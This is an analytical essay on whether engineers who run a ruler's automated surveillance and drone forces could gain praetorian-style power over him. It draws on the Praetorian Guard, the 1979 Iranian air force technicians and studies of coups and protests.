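Engineers could help overthrow a ruler by doing their jobs badly for a few hours. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent an armed column towards Moscow, and Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier expect future rulers to get such warnings from software that sorts intercepted messages, searches camera feeds and compiles regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts, degrade a feed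 or let a recognition system fail. Gunitsky and Schneier compare this to the Praetorian Guard's desertion of Nero.

Prigozhin said his men were about 200 kilometres from Moscow when they turned back. A column moving at 60 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in little more than three hours, so a short delay in raising the alert could be decisive. A delay would have hidden little of Prigozhin's revolt, because he announced it online and passers-by filmed his vehicles. It would be more useful to plotters who kept quiet, such as a general moving two battalions at night.

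The comparison with Nero is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "digital praetorians" suggests. Galba already had soldiers and a claim to the throne when the guard went over to him. Engineers who delay an alert also need a challenger with his own force. They can make his success more likely, but they have no say in who he is or what he does afterwards. He may not want to keep people who just betrayed his predecessor.

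### Five conditions

The history suggests that a group can dictate terms to a ruler for long only if he can't do without it, its members want the same thing and can act together, they can credibly threaten him, and no rival force can stop them.

| Condition | Praetorian Guard | Engineers who maintain an automated force |
|---|---|---|
| Indispensability | Weak, since a new emperor could bring his own men | Strong for weeks or months, then weaker as successors learn |
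| Acting together | Strong, with one camp and a common commander | Mixed, with daily contact but perhaps several employers |
| Credible threat | Strong, since they were armed and stood beside the emperor | They can stop the machines, but the ruler may be able to arrest them |
| No rival force | True until a frontier army arrived | True only if the ruler has kept no soldiers and no second system |
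| Shared interest | High pay and the survival of the emperor's office | Pay, but not necessarily a policy or a candidate |

Engineers have rare skills, which the Praetorian Guard lacked, but unlike the guard they have no weapons once the machines are off.

If 300 engineers threatened to ground the ruler's drones, carrying out the threat would also disarm the engineers. They work in a few buildings and the ruler knows where their families live, so a company of 150 soldiers could probably detain them all in one night. The engineers could protect themselves by setting up the drones beforehand to stop working unless one of them enters a code every day, so that arresting them would ground the drones. But the ruler could force someone to reveal the code, and one frightened colleague could warn him before the arrangement was ready. To be safer, the engineers would have to keep command of some of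 the drones and use them against the soldiers, which takes far more people and planning than grounding the drones does.

A ruler who has automated everything has nobody to arrest disloyal technicians, which is a strong reason to keep some human soldiers even if drones are better at everything else. To have 150 on duty at all times, in three shifts, he needs 450, not counting leave. He then has to worry about those 450 as Roman emperors worried about their guard, although the drones give him some protection against them. The soldiers and the technicians can restrain each other as long as they do not make a deal. A second system with its own maintainers could serve the same purpose, if those maintainers can take the machines back from the first staff.

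Engineers would find it harder to act together than their daily meetings suggest. Guardsmen shared a camp, a uniform and a commander who could bargain for them. An engineering staff might include foreign contractors, the ruler's cousins and employees of companies that compete for his money. They would be slow to trust a proposal for a joint demand, and whoever presented the demand would be the easiest to arrest.

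Unhappy engineers can also leave, as many Russian IT workers did in 2022. If 60 of the 300 dislike the ruler and 45 of those emigrate, only 15 are left who might want to organise against him. But those who stay become harder to replace and can ask for more money. If the ruler closes the border, he keeps the 45, who now have a grievance and nowhere else to go. Emigration deprives him of skills but probably makes a collective revolt less likely.

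Nearly all engineers share an interest in higher pay, but fewer would agree on whether the ruler should attack a neighbouring country, and fewer still on which general should succeed him. Foreign staff may not care who does, as long as he honours their contracts. Rome's guardsmen also disagreed about candidates, but they could settle the matter by accepting the highest offer. Engineers could do the same if a challenger were rich enough and they believed he would pay, though a new ruler may not pay, as Galba's guardsmen learned.

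### A raise, a veto and the throne

Higher pay is the easiest demand for engineers to win. One person can legally ask for it without allies or threats, and the ruler may offer it first. Most of the evidence that experts can extract favours, including Russia's draft exemptions, concerns gains of this kind. Overpaying 300 people costs a ruler some money but does not reduce his authority.

An open veto over policy is harder, because the engineers have to be able to repeat the threat. In the earlier example, the drones run for 20 days without a technician, and a successor needs 90 days to learn the job. If the ruler begins training successors on the day of the first demand, an immediate walkout would leave him without drones for 70 days. A walkout 70 days later would cause no gap, since the successors would be ready just as the drones stopped. The engineers therefore keep their power only if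 they can prevent the training, and they have a good chance of doing so because they would be the teachers. But a ruler who has received one ultimatum will look hard for other teachers, and may pay a foreign company to rebuild the whole system.

An unannounced veto is much more plausible. Suppose the ruler wants his drones to fire on people who gather after dark. An engineer who finds this repugnant can report that the cameras don't reliably distinguish a crowd from a queue at night, that testing will take four months, and that a mistake might hit the ruler's own police. The ruler can't tell whether these claims are true, though they may be, and he has no refusal to punish. Officers used to restrain rulers similarly, by carrying out orders slowly.

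This sort of veto works only where a technical excuse is believable, so an engineer can delay a firing rule but not a tax or a treaty. It also fails if a rival engineer tells the ruler that the work would take only a week. If the ruler rents his system from abroad, the supplier's government may have a more effective veto, because it can withdraw access openly and he can't arrest anyone for it.

Engineers who wanted to choose the ruler would need a candidate, control of enough machines to install him, and acceptance by everyone else with weapons. The Praetorian Guard had a candidate and enough force to install him in 69 and in 193, but its emperors fell because the frontier armies refused to accept them. Engineers who controlled every armed machine in the country might not need anybody's acceptance. But it is then hard to see why the person in command of the machines would stay behind the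 scenes, since Macrinus and the Mamluks took power themselves.

### Technicians in a revolution

The nearest thing to a revolt of maintainers took place in Iran in February 1979, among the *homafaran*, the technicians who serviced the Iranian air force's aircraft. The air force was the Shah's favourite branch. *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military* (Roberts, 1996) reports that it grew from 22,000 people and 140 combat aircraft in 1971 to 100,000 people and 459 aircraft in 1978. The Shah had also protected himself thoroughly against a coup. He made the heads of the army, navy and air force report to him separately, placed personal enemies alternately in the chain of command, and had to approve every military take-off and landing.

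After a year of protests, the Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979. A new prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, was left to govern, but it was doubtful that the army supported him. Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution, returned from exile on 1 February, and a week later air force personnel in uniform went to salute him. The Islamic Republic later made the salute an annual event, which *The Air Force Salutes Their Leader* interprets as an attempt to preserve the charisma of Khomeini's leadership.

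Fighting then broke out at an air base in Tehran between the technicians and troops loyal to the monarchy. *The Iranian Military Under the Islamic Republic* (Schahgaldian 1987) dates the first heavy shooting to 9 February, while Small Wars Journal reports that the technicians started the fight on the 10th. The technicians got hold of weapons, and guerrillas and other civilians joined in. Revolutionaries attacked barracks and police stations across the city. On 11 February the generals declared themselves neutral and called their troops back to barracks, and the monarchy fell.

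In those last days the technicians fought with guns. Their skill with aircraft mattered very little, because grounding fighter jets made no difference to a government that was losing its police stations. The case is therefore good evidence that technical staff can rebel together and that their defection can encourage others, but not that they can bring down a ruler by withholding or corrupting their work.

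The monarchy might also have fallen without them. Roberts describes soldiers who deserted, refused to fire on crowds, or shot comrades to stop them from firing, all before the Shah left. The army's leaders were in no better state. An American general urged the Iranian chief of staff to start planning for different outcomes, and the chief of staff asked the Americans to do it for him. Small Wars Journal adds that subordinates had murdered officers of the Imperial Guard, and that a commander who was supposed to put down the February revolt defected. When the generals met on 11 February, their main complaint was that their army was no longer reliable. *How the Shah's Imperial Army Failed to Protect the Pahlavi Dynasty*, which draws on more than 100 hours of interviews, puts part of the blame on Bakhtiar's position, since the military would not heed a prime minister who had not settled into his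 post.

Oil workers, another skilled group, may have mattered more than the air force technicians. Jafari (2018) argues in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* that they played a pivotal role. The Shah had held on to power through months of mass demonstrations before their strikes began in September 1978, and the strikes lasted until the revolution succeeded. Unlike the technicians, the oil workers used the government's inability to run their industry without them, though they too had millions of other people on their side.

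The technicians probably affected when the government fell more than whether it fell. An army that still trusted its commanders could have retaken one air base. Schahgaldian thinks the open split in the military emboldened revolutionaries to attack by giving them a sense of impunity. This fits Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers join the side they expect to win.

### Why the technicians did not rule

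Khomeini already had the beginnings of a government. PBS (2010) records that on 12 January, four days before the Shah left, he formed a Revolutionary Council to direct the revolution. The technicians who saluted him had sided with him and had no candidate of their own. They seem to have gained some prestige, however. Schahgaldian reports that for a time after the revolution, low-ranking air force personnel were the only servicemen who could appear on the streets in uniform, because of their revolutionary reputation.

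Iran's new rulers did not trust the armed forces as a whole. *Artesh and Revolution* (Hassan-Yari, 2011) describes how they kept the old state institutions and created Islamic ones to do the same jobs. The Revolutionary Guards, or Pasdaran, became the army's rival. By July 1979 some 250,000 soldiers, about 60 per cent of the total, had deserted. The government expelled foreign military technicians and then purged the forces in several stages. The air force, the navy and army aviation lost many people, even though the government could train very few new specialists.

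Scarce skills do not guarantee influence. Iran's revolutionaries removed specialists they could not easily replace because they feared a coup more than a weak air force. Thaler (2023) concludes that this focus on coups, and then on domestic rebels, damaged the military's effectiveness, and that only the hesitancy of the invading Iraqi forces saved the government. A ruler who fears a coup may likewise accept a great deal of damage to his drone force to get rid of engineers he suspects, though whether he survives will depend on how soon someone attacks him.

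Skill did help some officers keep their jobs. In the mid-1980s many who had trained under the Shah were still serving, particularly in the more technical branches. But the government was making itself less dependent on them. From 1983 the Revolutionary Guards broke the regular military's monopoly on producing and repairing arms at home, much as a cautious ruler might set up a second engineering staff. Schahgaldian thought any threat to Khomeini's successors was more likely to come from the Guards than from the regular military. Severus's family had likewise been at risk from the guard he created to replace the old Praetorians.

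### Whether the police still matter more

Engineers may also not take over the guard's role because, as Lian argues, autocrats still need henchmen for enforcement. On this view, a ruler in 2026 should worry at least as much about his police as about the people who maintain his cameras.

Kling quotes a count by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, in which 44 authoritarian regimes fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated ten, and another 19 lost elections, many of which followed mass protest campaigns. Software can identify the people in a crowd, but a ruler without armed machines needs policemen to disperse it. Those policemen can also arrest his engineers, so he still has a rival force to check them, which he would lose if he automated completely.

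If AI surveillance exposes disobedient officials, as *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* predicts, the police will have less room to shirk than Lian suggests. But the ruler would need engineers to maintain the surveillance system, so he would be trading some of his dependence on the police for dependence on the engineers.

The two arguments are compatible while a force is only partly automated. Suppose the police and the engineers each fail a ruler in 5 per cent of crises, independently of each other. If either group could save him alone, he would be in danger only when both failed, which would happen in 0.25 per cent of crises. If he needs both, because the police rely on the engineers' software to direct them, he would be in danger when either failed, in 9.75 per cent of crises. Most rulers who buy AI surveillance today are probably closer to the second case, because they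 still need the police and now depend on engineers as well.

Lian's objection is much weaker if machines also make the arrests. The engineers' power to disable the ruler's force would then be greatest, and he could send only other machines against them. If AI eventually replaced the engineers too, no human staff would be left to become a praetorian class.
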